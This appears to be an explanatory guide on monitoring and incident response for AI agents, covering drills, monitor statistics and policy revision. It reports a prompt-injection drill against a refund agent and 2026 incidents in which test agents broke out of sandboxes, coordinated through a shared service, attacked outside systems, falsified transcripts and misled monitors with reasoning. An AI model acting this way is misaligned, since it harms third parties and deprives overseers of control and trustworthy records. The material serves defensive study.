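AWS also lists ways that emergency procedures fail. Runbooks and contact lists refer to retired systems and people who have moved on. Teams test each recovery step separately but never all of them together. Some organisations keep the instructions in a system that depends on the agents, so staff can't open them when the agents fail. A full drill reveals all of these problems if participants must use the real runbook and contact list.

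### One drill, minute by minute

The lead records three intervals. The time to alert runs from the agent's first harmful action until the monitor sends an alert. The time to acknowledgement runs from the alert until a person confirms that they are dealing with it. The time to containment runs from the first harmful action until the agent can do no more harm. Some organisations measure time to containment from the alert instead, which leaves out any delay by the monitor, so a slow monitor looks better and figures from different organisations may not be comparable.

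Suppose the online shop's audit found that an instruction in a customer's message could reach the refund agent through an order note. The shop simulates this with a copy of its agents, connected only to test orders and a test payment-service account. The alerts go to the real staff on duty, who don't know about the drill. The times below are invented.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 13:45 | The lead confirms that the agents can reach only test accounts and that the stop switch works |
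| 14:00 | A tester posing as a customer sends a message with a planted instruction, which the first agent copies into an order note |
| 14:04 | The refund agent reads the note and pays a refund that the shop doesn't owe |
| 14:07 | After a third refund to the same customer, the monitor sends a medium-severity alert to the payments team |
| 14:10 | The tester switches to another test customer to avoid attention, and no further alert follows |
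| 14:17 | Nobody has responded, so the alert system phones the engineer on duty |
| 14:19 | The engineer acknowledges the alert and opens the trace |
| 14:24 | The engineer finds the planted note and opens the runbook, but has no permission to suspend the agent |
| 14:29 | The operations manager suspends the agent, but two refunds already in the queue still go out |
| 14:33 | The engineer withdraws the agent's payment credential |
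| 14:34 | A trial refund fails, which confirms containment |
| 14:40 | The lead announces that this was a drill and collects everyone's notes |
| 14:50 | The team reverses the refunds, deletes the note, restores the credential and processes one normal order |

The time to alert was 3 minutes, the time to acknowledgement 12 minutes and the time to containment 30 minutes. The agent paid eleven refunds, eight of them after the alert. A perfect monitor would have saved only 3 of the 30 minutes. Most of the delay came from a queue nobody was watching and a permission the engineer didn't have. The drill also showed that suspending the agent doesn't stop queued refunds, so the runbook should list withdrawing the credential first.

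The lead must be able to end a drill early, for example if an action goes outside the agreed limits, a real customer is affected, a real incident occurs elsewhere or the logs that the observer relies on are lost. Everyone involved should be able to stop the drill without first proving that something is wrong, since the shop can repeat it next week.

Afterwards the testers and the defenders compare their logs and go through the events together. For each of the testers' actions, they ask whether it appeared in the trace, whether the monitor flagged it, who saw the alert and what that person thought it meant. Both groups are needed because the defenders don't know about the switch to another customer at 14:10, having received no alert about it, and the testers don't know why the payments team ignored the first alert for ten minutes. Perhaps the team had learnt that medium-severity alerts could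 wait until the next day, which would be a fault in the policy, not the people.

### How tests caused real harm in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that AI agents had attacked outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests measured how well models could hack, not how well staff responded to alerts. But they were set up much like red-team exercises, with agents as the attackers, so they show how one can go wrong.

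In Anthropic's case, a misconfiguration had left Claude models connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, all four incidents occurred in tests from the same partner, and none of the prompts listed the systems in scope. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. The model recognised the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

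Supervision was also weak. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic acknowledged in its first account of the incidents that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified three of the incidents by the next day.

SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in the fourth incident, the model accidentally broke its target, which made the task impossible. The model tried eight times to leave the task, but the exercise had no working exit. It then looked for other ways to finish and attacked a third party's machine.

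In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that everything was a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Under either explanation, someone planning an exercise can't rely on a prompt or the model's judgement in place of a closed connection.

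OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test called ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, but all of the sandboxes used the same internal service for installing software. The agents used that service as a message board, and according to OpenAI, it also contained the flaw that let them reach the internet.

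The agents that first looked for a way to cheat usually had tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. METR's counts are somewhat uncertain because three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had over a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

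In OpenAI's case, alerts did fire before the attack. The company's own report gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about activity in the research environment. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that stopping the run isn't required |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brings the shared service down. Responders discover that someone has gained administrator access, and take the service offline |
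| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |

The June alert reached people who investigated it and correctly traced the activity to a known test. This may have reassured them, as it might reassure staff in any exercise that deliberately generates suspicious activity. In July, responders repaired the service, but the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't realise that the message board existed or what it meant. A lower alert threshold would not have fixed either mistake. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier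 response.

OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company already knew what to look for when it made the estimate. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in and still didn't prevent it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident on 28 July. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems during a routine test. Agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. According to Out-Law, law firm Pinsent Masons' legal news service, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but hadn't explicitly told them what they were prohibited from doing there.

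AISI declared an incident, ended the tests, quarantined the affected environments and contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. Later that day it disabled access to the tested models for all users. The hour is measured from discovery, so it isn't a time to containment as defined above, but it is far shorter than the weeks between OpenAI's first alert and its containment of the agents. AISI's team saw traffic leaving the institute's systems, a sign that didn't depend on how the agents described their own work, and stopped the tests before it had a full explanation.

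### What a safe exercise needs

Most of these failures have a specific remedy. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to practices that include many of these remedies. By default, tests run in a sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model. Testers must verify this configuration before every evaluation. For the shop, they would try to reach an outside website and the live payment service from inside the test environment, and start only if both attempts fail.

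A configuration check would probably not have found the unknown flaw at OpenAI. Anthropic therefore also asks testers, before the real test begins, to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape. They should do this without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The check should include every service the sandboxes share. OpenAI has since added a separate layer of network controls outside the sandbox, so that breaking one barrier no longer gives access to the internet.

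The task must also be possible. Anthropic asks testers to confirm this in advance, because agents that can't complete a challenge often look for another way to do it. A target can still break during the run, as the fourth Anthropic incident showed, so the agent also needs a way to give up that ends the run. Human testers under pressure to produce a finding should likewise be able to report that they found nothing.

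The instructions should list the permitted targets and actions and state limits as orders rather than facts. Anthropic's example is to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The order still applies if a configuration error leaves the agent with a connection. The statement of fact would then be false, and the agent may conclude that whatever it reaches is part of the exercise.

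During the run, a monitor given the exercise's scope should check the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the agent goes outside that scope, the monitor should end the exercise and alert a person. The monitors that protect ordinary products are unsuitable because they would stop a properly contained test just as quickly as one that had gone out of scope. When Anthropic ran its standard cybersecurity classifiers on three of the incidents, they flagged each run within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise.

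An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested another monitor, which reviews transcripts after a run, on the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

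Hiding the reasoning isn't always better, though. In another of the incidents, the same monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model hadn't written in its reasoning that it had caused harm. It is safer to check each run both with and without the reasoning, and to investigate any run that either check flags.

The observer also needs records that the agents can't change. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The lead should still be able to check the transcripts against a log of network traffic and tool calls kept outside the test environment.

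Finally, someone has to be responsible for stopping a suspicious run. Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, the on-call staff let a suspicious run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have required them to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

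An hour could pass between detection and a pause, and an agent can do a lot in that time. If an exercise could affect outsiders, the monitor should block the action before a person reviews it, as Anthropic's new classifier does. The delay is more acceptable if the exercise can reach only test accounts.

Better models reduce the danger but don't remove it. Anthropic simulated the conditions of the incidents, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. The rates may be different in real systems, because models can behave differently when they detect a test, but they are too high for anyone to rely on the agent to avoid harmful actions.

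If containment fails, the people affected need to know quickly. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July, but it could reach only two of them at first. The plan for an exercise should therefore name the person who will warn outsiders and list emergency contacts for every outside service the agent can access. For the shop's drill, that list might contain only the payment service and the courier.

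## How to measure alerts and how many tests are enough

Fault tests, red-team exercises and audits produce counts, such as 27 alerts from 30 injected faults. These counts are easy to misread because failures are much rarer in live traffic than in tests, and because results from a small number of tests can vary a lot by chance.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and precision

A run is either a failure or harmless, and a monitor either raises an alert or doesn't. This gives four possible outcomes:

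| | Alert | No alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | True alert | Miss |
| Harmless run | False alert | Correct pass |

The standard measures come from counting each outcome:

> Detection rate = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + misses)
>
> False alarm rate = false alerts ÷ (false alerts + correct passes)
>
> Precision = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)

The detection rate and the false alarm rate describe the monitor, but precision also depends on how common failures are. If p is the share of runs that fail, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then

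> Precision = pD ÷ (pD + (1 − p)F)

Suppose the online shop's agents complete 100,000 runs a day and 10 of them fail, so p is 0.0001. The shop can choose between a sensitive monitor and a selective one:

| | Sensitive monitor | Selective monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate | 90% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| True alerts per day | 9 | 8 |
| False alerts per day | about 1,000 | about 100 |
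| Precision | 0.9% | 7.4% |
| Reviewers needed | 42 | 4.5 |

The last row again assumes that each person does 24 twenty-minute reviews a day. If the shop has only one reviewer, who picks alerts at random, that person will find about one real failure every five days with the sensitive monitor and nearly two a day with the selective one. The selective monitor is much more useful here, even though its detection rate is lower.

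Rates also depend on whether the monitor evaluates whole runs or single tool calls. If a run has 20 calls and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alert, about 18% of harmless runs will trigger at least one. In practice, false alerts cluster, so they affect fewer runs than this calculation suggests. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a detector with a nominal flag rate of 5% per call. Independent flags would have affected about 69% of runs, but the actual share was 59%. An organisation that halts a run after any alert should measure the false alert rate per run.

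### False alarms from published monitors

Researchers usually test monitors on data with far more failures than live traffic has. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations in which attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. The paper also calculates how its own detectors would perform if attacks were rarer. One had an AUROC of 0.879, which means it would score a random attack above a random harmless run 87.9% of the time (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). If 2% of runs were attacks, this detector would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

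Measured precision also depends on which harmless runs are in the test. At the same attack rate, the detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when they all resembled attacks. A team that tests a rule only on ordinary harmless runs may therefore overestimate its precision by a factor of three.

*StepShield* (2026) compared a fixed-rule monitor with a language model on a set of runs, 8.1% of which had gone wrong. At that rate, 60% of the language model's alerts were true. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that judges a coding agent's risky actions before they run, so that a person doesn't have to approve them. The table shows what the reported rates would produce if one run in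 10,000 were a failure (for auto mode, one action in 10,000).

| Monitor | Detection rate | False alarm rate | False alerts per true alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules | 86% | 78% | 9,100 |
| Language model on the same runs | 95.4% | 5.6% | 590 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift benchmark | 87.4% | 31.3% | 3,600 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo benchmark | 88.3% | 3.8% | 430 |
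| Auto mode | 83% | 0.4% | 48 |

AlignmentCheck's false alarm rate was eight times higher on one benchmark than on the other, with the same prompt and model. An organisation therefore has to measure the rate on its own traffic instead of relying on a published figure, and measure it again when its agents get new tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names that one detector knew from training, its false alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% at the same threshold.

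Training a monitor for the task can greatly reduce false alarms. In *AgentForesight* (2026), general-purpose models raised false alarms on 43% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) to 98% (the small Gemma3-4B) of the safe runs they audited, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained as an auditor raised them on 2.4%. At that rate, the shop would still get about 2,400 false alerts a day.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

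Lowering a threshold catches more failures but raises more false alerts, so the best setting depends on what each mistake costs. Let q be the probability that a run is a failure, given its score. C_false is the cost of an alert on a harmless run, and C_miss is the cost of a failure that raises no alert. Alerting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_false, and not alerting has an expected cost of q × C_miss. Alerting is cheaper when

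> (1 − q) × C_false < q × C_miss

Adding q × C_false to both sides gives C_false < q × (C_false + C_miss). The rule is therefore to alert when

> q > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alert costs the shop $10 in staff time and a missed failure costs $990, the threshold is 1%. If a missed failure costs only $90, the threshold is 10%. C_miss, the cost of a missed failure, should include only damage that an alert could prevent. For example, an irreversible bank transfer costs the same whether or not an alert follows it.

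The rule needs a true probability, and a monitor's score often isn't one. Suppose half the runs in the monitor's training data were failures, and it gives a live run a score of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. In the shop, harmless runs outnumber failures by 9,999 to 1, so the odds fall to 99 to 9,999. That is a probability of about 1%, which only just reaches the shop's threshold. The team can check the scores by grouping runs into score bands, reviewing a sample from each band and comparing the share of failures with the score.

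Organisations that can't put a price on a missed failure can choose the highest false alarm rate they will accept, then use known harmless runs to find the lowest threshold that stays under it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared several ways to limit false alarms from a monitor of mathematical reasoning. Simple methods that adjusted one threshold raised alerts earlier, but more complex methods eventually detected more wrong solutions.

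Another option is to make false alerts less disruptive. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic can therefore tolerate false alerts that would be too disruptive if each one stopped the run.

### When there are more alerts than reviewers

The cost rule may call for more alerts than staff can review. Each alert then has a further cost, because it takes up time that a reviewer could have spent on another one. If V is the value of that lost review, the shop should alert when q × C_miss − (1 − q) × C_false is greater than V, which gives

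> q > (C_false + V) ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

With costs of $10 and $990 and a V of $40, the threshold rises from 1% to 5%. In practice, reviewers don't have to calculate V. They can sort the alerts by how much loss they expect each minute of work to prevent and go down the list until their time runs out, and the point where they stop is the threshold.

Reviewers find the most problems at the top of such a list. In Advani's study of false success claims, the 5% of runs that the simple classifier rated most suspicious contained 51% of the false claims, and the next 5% contained another 21%.

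Security teams have long had too many alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, explains that because attacks are rare, even very accurate detectors produce an unmanageable number of false alerts. It suggests tracking the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. The burnout figure that Srikumar and Nguyen cite is weaker evidence, because burnout has other causes and doesn't show how many real threats analysts miss.

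Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct measurement, although the participants were approving a coding agent's actions, not triaging security alerts. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They caught 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

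Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the testers weren't working on code they cared about, so people may do better in their own jobs. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start. The decline suggests that a monitor's detection rate overstates how many failures an organisation stops. If a monitor flags 90% of failures and reviewers recognise only 13.6% of those, the combined detection rate is about 12%.

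### What a clean result proves

Suppose the shop injects 30 independent failures and the monitor catches them all. If its true detection rate is d, the probability of this result is d multiplied by itself 30 times. Setting that equal to 5% gives

> d³⁰ = 0.05, so d = 0.905

A monitor with a true detection rate of about 90% would therefore still pass the whole test one time in 20. The shop can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 90%, but not that it is 100%. The same calculation gives the number of tests needed to support other claims:

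| Detection rate to show with 95% confidence | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The team should choose the number of tests in advance. If it keeps testing until it gets 29 catches in a row, even a mediocre monitor will eventually pass. These figures apply only to the mix of failures in the test. If 30 tests are split evenly among ten fault types, each type gets three tests, and catching all three shows only that the detection rate for that type is at least 37%.

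A review of quiet runs (those that raised no alert) works the same way. If a share h of them contain an undetected failure, the probability of finding none in n random runs is (1 − h)ⁿ. For a small h, this probability falls to 5% when h is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If reviewers read 3,000 quiet runs and find no failure, up to about 0.1% of quiet runs may still contain one. For the shop, that is 100 a day, ten times the 10 failures it assumed in total. To lower that limit to 10 a day, reviewers would have to read 30,000 quiet runs without finding a failure, which would take 10,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

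A test with no false alarms needs the same caution. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors raised no false alerts on 825 harmless runs, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, the shop would get 400 false alerts a day.

If a live monitor raises no alerts, its precision can't be calculated, because that would mean dividing by zero. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports on a monitor in a production agent system that raised no alerts in 12 days. The researchers had committed beforehand to report no precision figure in that case. They did learn that the monitor wouldn't flood anyone with false alerts under those conditions.

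### Sampling by risk group

Reading 30,000 traces is unrealistic, but the shop doesn't need the same certainty about every kind of run. It can divide runs into risk groups and review more of the dangerous ones. Suppose 5,000 of the daily runs pay a refund and the other 95,000 only answer questions. A random sample of 3,000 runs would include about 150 refunds. Even if reviewers found no failures in those 150, up to 2% of refund runs, or 100 a day, could still be failing.

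If the shop instead reviews 1,000 refund runs and 2,000 others, a clean result lowers the limit for refunds to about 0.3%, or 15 a day. The limit for the other runs rises to about 140 a day. This is a good trade if wrong answers do little harm and wrong refunds are expensive. The shop can also group runs by the tools the agent used, the type of customer or whether the score fell just below the alert threshold. It should still select runs at random within each group.

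To estimate the total number of hidden failures, the team has to scale up the failure count from each group separately. If reviewers find two failures among the 1,000 sampled refunds and none among the other 2,000 sampled runs, the estimate is 10 a day, which is 0.2% of the 5,000 refunds. Applying the combined rate of two in 3,000 to all 100,000 runs would give 67, which is far too high because refunds are overrepresented in the sample.

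### Why near-copies don't count

All these calculations assume independent tests. If a team writes three failure scenarios and rewords each one ten times, it has 30 tests, but a monitor that catches one wording will probably catch the other nine. A common approximation for the effective number of tests is

> n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the number of tests, m is the number of versions of each scenario, and r measures how similar the results of the versions are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With 30 tests, ten versions each and an r of 0.8, the effective number is about 3.7. Even four independent catches out of four would support a detection rate of only about 47%, compared with 90% for 30 independent tests.

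Repeated runs of one injected fault show how much an agent varies, but they too provide little information about faults that nobody has tried. Abbasi and colleagues had 2,686 traces from AgentDojo that came from only 117 combinations of task and setting, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling the 117 groups instead of the individual traces. The shop's team can resample its scenarios in the same way. If possible, it should use its next ten tests on ten new scenarios instead of repeating old ones.

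### Whether simulated failures resemble real ones

Even a large set of independent tests is misleading if real failures look different from the tested ones. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, warns that controlled tests before release can't account for the variety of real use.

Anthropic tested auto mode on both kinds of failure. The monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data out and 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, in which the agent had mostly overstepped while trying to help. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different kinds of failure, and with only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly classified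 the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the change's history. People who invent attacks may not think to include such ambiguous requests.

Staged attacks can also be too easy to recognise. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the harmless runs, so a monitor could get a nearly perfect score by searching for them. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift. Some had near-perfect scores on AgentDrift itself, but none did better than guessing on AgentDojo.

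One remedy is to start from real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI replays earlier conversations with a new model and measures how often it misbehaves. The replays gave a better estimate than earlier production data in 8 of the 11 cases where the frequency of a type of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI has also applied the method to agent runs with tools. The shop could take a real trace of a refund and change one tool result. But a replay can contain only situations that have already occurred, so the team still has to invent failures for new tools and new attacks.

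### Models that recognise tests

A failure simulation can also mislead if the agent recognises it and behaves better than usual. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and after each one asked the model questions such as whether the user had a genuine need or was assessing the model. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models. The researchers treat these scores as an upper limit, since a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the question during a task.

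The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' saying they were in a test had little effect on what they did. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, also treats noticing a test and acting differently as separate. A high recognition score is therefore a reason to doubt a clean result, but it doesn't prove the model was pretending.

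An agent that recognises a simulation may refuse to take the forbidden action the test needs, leaving the monitor with nothing to detect. The team can avoid this by writing the action into a stored trace and sending the trace to the monitor. The problem doesn't arise when software creates the fault, for example by making a tool return outdated data, because the fault occurs whether or not the agent suspects a test. The team can also compare how often agents mention being tested in simulations and in live traffic. In OpenAI's replays the rates were similar to those in production, while traditional tests raised suspicion more often.

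### Cheap checks first, costlier checks after

Running the best available monitor on every run is expensive. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all use of tools by GPT-6 Astra in its external deployment for misaligned behaviour, at "significant compute cost". Anthropic's constitutional classifiers avoid much of this cost by passing only what a cheap check flags to a costlier one. With two such checks, the average cost per run is

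> cost of the cheap check + (share passed on × cost of the costlier check)

The first check passes on a share pD + (1 − p)F of cases, where D and F are its detection and false alarm rates. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) applied this formula to factory inspection and found that 85% of the images passed on were false alarms. The shop's failures are so rare that almost everything passed on is a false alarm, so the saving depends on the first check's false alarm rate.

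In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) break down the compute used by the constitutional classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic, so together they used 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than their earlier single classifier, but updating the second classifier alone accounted for a threefold reduction.

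The lightweight check used about 77% of the remaining compute because it ran on all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced it with a probe, a small calculation on numbers the model already produces as it writes. This cut the system's compute by another factor of eight. They tried it on production traffic in shadow mode, recording its flags without acting on them, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

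Auto mode also works in two steps. A fast check gives a yes-or-no answer, and if it flags an action, the same model checks again, reasoning before it decides. The fast check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real dangerous ones. Both steps together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of the real dangerous ones. If the shop's runs had the same rates, the fast check alone would give about 9 true and 8,500 false alerts a day, and both steps together would give about 8 true and 400 false.

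According to *Agentic Security* (2026), a second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. The two checks' detection rates then multiply, and so do their false alarm rates. If each flags 10% of harmless runs, both would flag only 1%. If they make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing, and the paper calls two prompts to one model "one detector with extra latency". Auto mode's results contradict the strong form of this claim. Its two steps use the same model and almost the same prompt, yet the second removed about 95% of the false alarms, probably because it can reason.

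When a fast check decides which runs go to a slower one, the slower check can't catch failures that the fast one let through. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested this on a system that looks for overlays on web pages, and halving the traffic to the second check lost about a third of the real cases. A slower check also may not be more accurate. Advani's classifier took about a millisecond per run and found far more false claims of success than a language model that took four seconds. The shop should therefore measure each check separately before combining them, and its sample of quiet runs should include some that the fast check let through.

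## How findings are turned into a revised policy

Audits and simulations show where an alerting policy falls short, but missed failures can require very different changes. If a team adds a rule after every miss, it will soon have more alerts than its reviewers can read, and some of those rules will detect failures that a small repair to a tool would have prevented. The policy's owners therefore have to choose the right kind of change, test it on past and live traffic, and keep a record that lets them undo it.

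### Choosing the kind of change

For each finding, the owners can answer the questions in the table below, starting at the top. They should go through the whole table even after a "yes", because one failure can have several causes.

| Question | If yes |
| --- | --- |
| Could the organisation prevent the failure without stopping useful work? | Remove the permission or repair the tool |
| Do the records lack something a monitor needs to tell this failure from a harmless run? | Record more data |
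| Is this a kind of failure that no rule covers? | Add a rule |
| Does a rule measure the right thing but fire too rarely, too late or too often? | Move its threshold |
| Did the alert go to someone who couldn't act on it, or who saw it too late? | Change the severity or the recipient |
| Did the right person see the alert in time, and the harm continue anyway? | Change the intervention |
| Does an alert need no action, or repeat another alert? | Retire the rule |

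Prevention comes first because reviewers then have nothing to check. If the online shop's refund agent can also issue gift cards but hasn't done so for six months, removing the gift card tool is better than writing a rule about it. IMDA recommends blocking a forbidden tool in the access controls instead of instructing the agent not to use it, especially for higher-risk actions. It makes an exception for risks that fixed rules can't easily define, such as harmful content, where a model may be the best safeguard.

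Moving a threshold is the easiest change to make, so teams are likely to overuse it. For example, a lower threshold wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's staff had already received an alert and let the run continue. OpenAI needed a different intervention, and the plan of action in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes a centralised incident response process. The plan also covers network and access limits, better alerting and monitoring of the models' reasoning, so one incident led to several of the changes in the table.

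### A refund paid twice

The rest of the procedure is easiest to follow through one case. All the figures for the shop are invented.

The shop's refund agent asks the payment service to pay a customer $60. The service pays, but its reply gets lost and the call times out. The agent assumes the payment failed and requests it again, so the customer is paid twice. Customers rarely report overpayments, so the shop discovers the problem only when an auditor compares September's payments with what each customer was owed. The auditor finds that 24 of 150,000 refunds were paid twice.

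The shop had an alert that fired when more than 5% of calls to the payment service failed within an hour. In September, 300 refund calls timed out, or 0.2%, and the worst hour reached only 3%. Lowering the threshold to 2% would have triggered an alert on the two days when the service was slow. But it would have missed the six double payments on other days, and it couldn't have distinguished the 24 harmful timeouts from the 276 harmless ones. The shop therefore needs a new rule that measures something other than the error rate.

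Before writing a new alerting rule, the team asks whether it could prevent the failure instead. If the failure is a repeated action, an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system ignore repeats, would prevent it in most cases. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services such as billing and email, with faults that left it unclear whether an action had happened. When only the reply was lost, the strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked for it before retrying. When the original request was still in transit, the check found nothing, and the same models repeated the action in 56% of runs. Once every service accepted keys, the overall rate of repeated actions fell from 28% to 4%.

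Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem when nobody knows how long a request may take to arrive. If a request is lost, the agent must eventually send it again to finish the task. If the request is only late, every check up to that moment gives the same answer as it would for a lost request, so the agent sends it again too, and the customer gets two payments. Waiting longer helps only if there is a known limit on the delay. In Li's tests with delays of up to two hours, agents that waited an hour before checking still repeated 16% of the actions.

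Keys can also fail to prevent repeats. In Li's tests, agents that reused the original key never caused a repeat, but agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new one for the retry often did. Mansoor and colleagues avoid relying on the agent by computing the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time period. But a retry in the next time period gets a new key and can go through as a second payment. The shop's engineers should therefore create one key per refund and keep it until the refund is settled. The shop schedules this work for November but still wants an alert to cover the weeks until then and double payments with other causes.

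### Writing the rule and backtesting it

The team's first draft raises an alert whenever the shop makes two payments on one order within 24 hours. The monitor has to count payments in the payment service's records. The trace of a double refund shows one call that timed out and one that succeeded, so a rule that counted successful calls in the trace would find only one payment. The agent's final message is also unreliable, since Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had repeated an action.

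Backtesting means running a proposed rule over stored traces to see what it would have flagged. Similarly, when a business adds or changes a rule for blocking payments, the payment company Stripe searches past payments for matches and lists them for inspection. The shop's team joins September's traces to the payment records for the same days and runs the draft rule over both.

The rule flags 510 orders, of which 22 are real double payments, a precision of 4.3%. It produces 17 alerts a day, which at 20 minutes each would take up most of one reviewer's day. The other 488 orders are legitimate split refunds. In 430 of them the customer had returned two items separately, in 46 the shop had divided the refund for one item between a gift card and a bank card, and the remaining 12 had various other causes.

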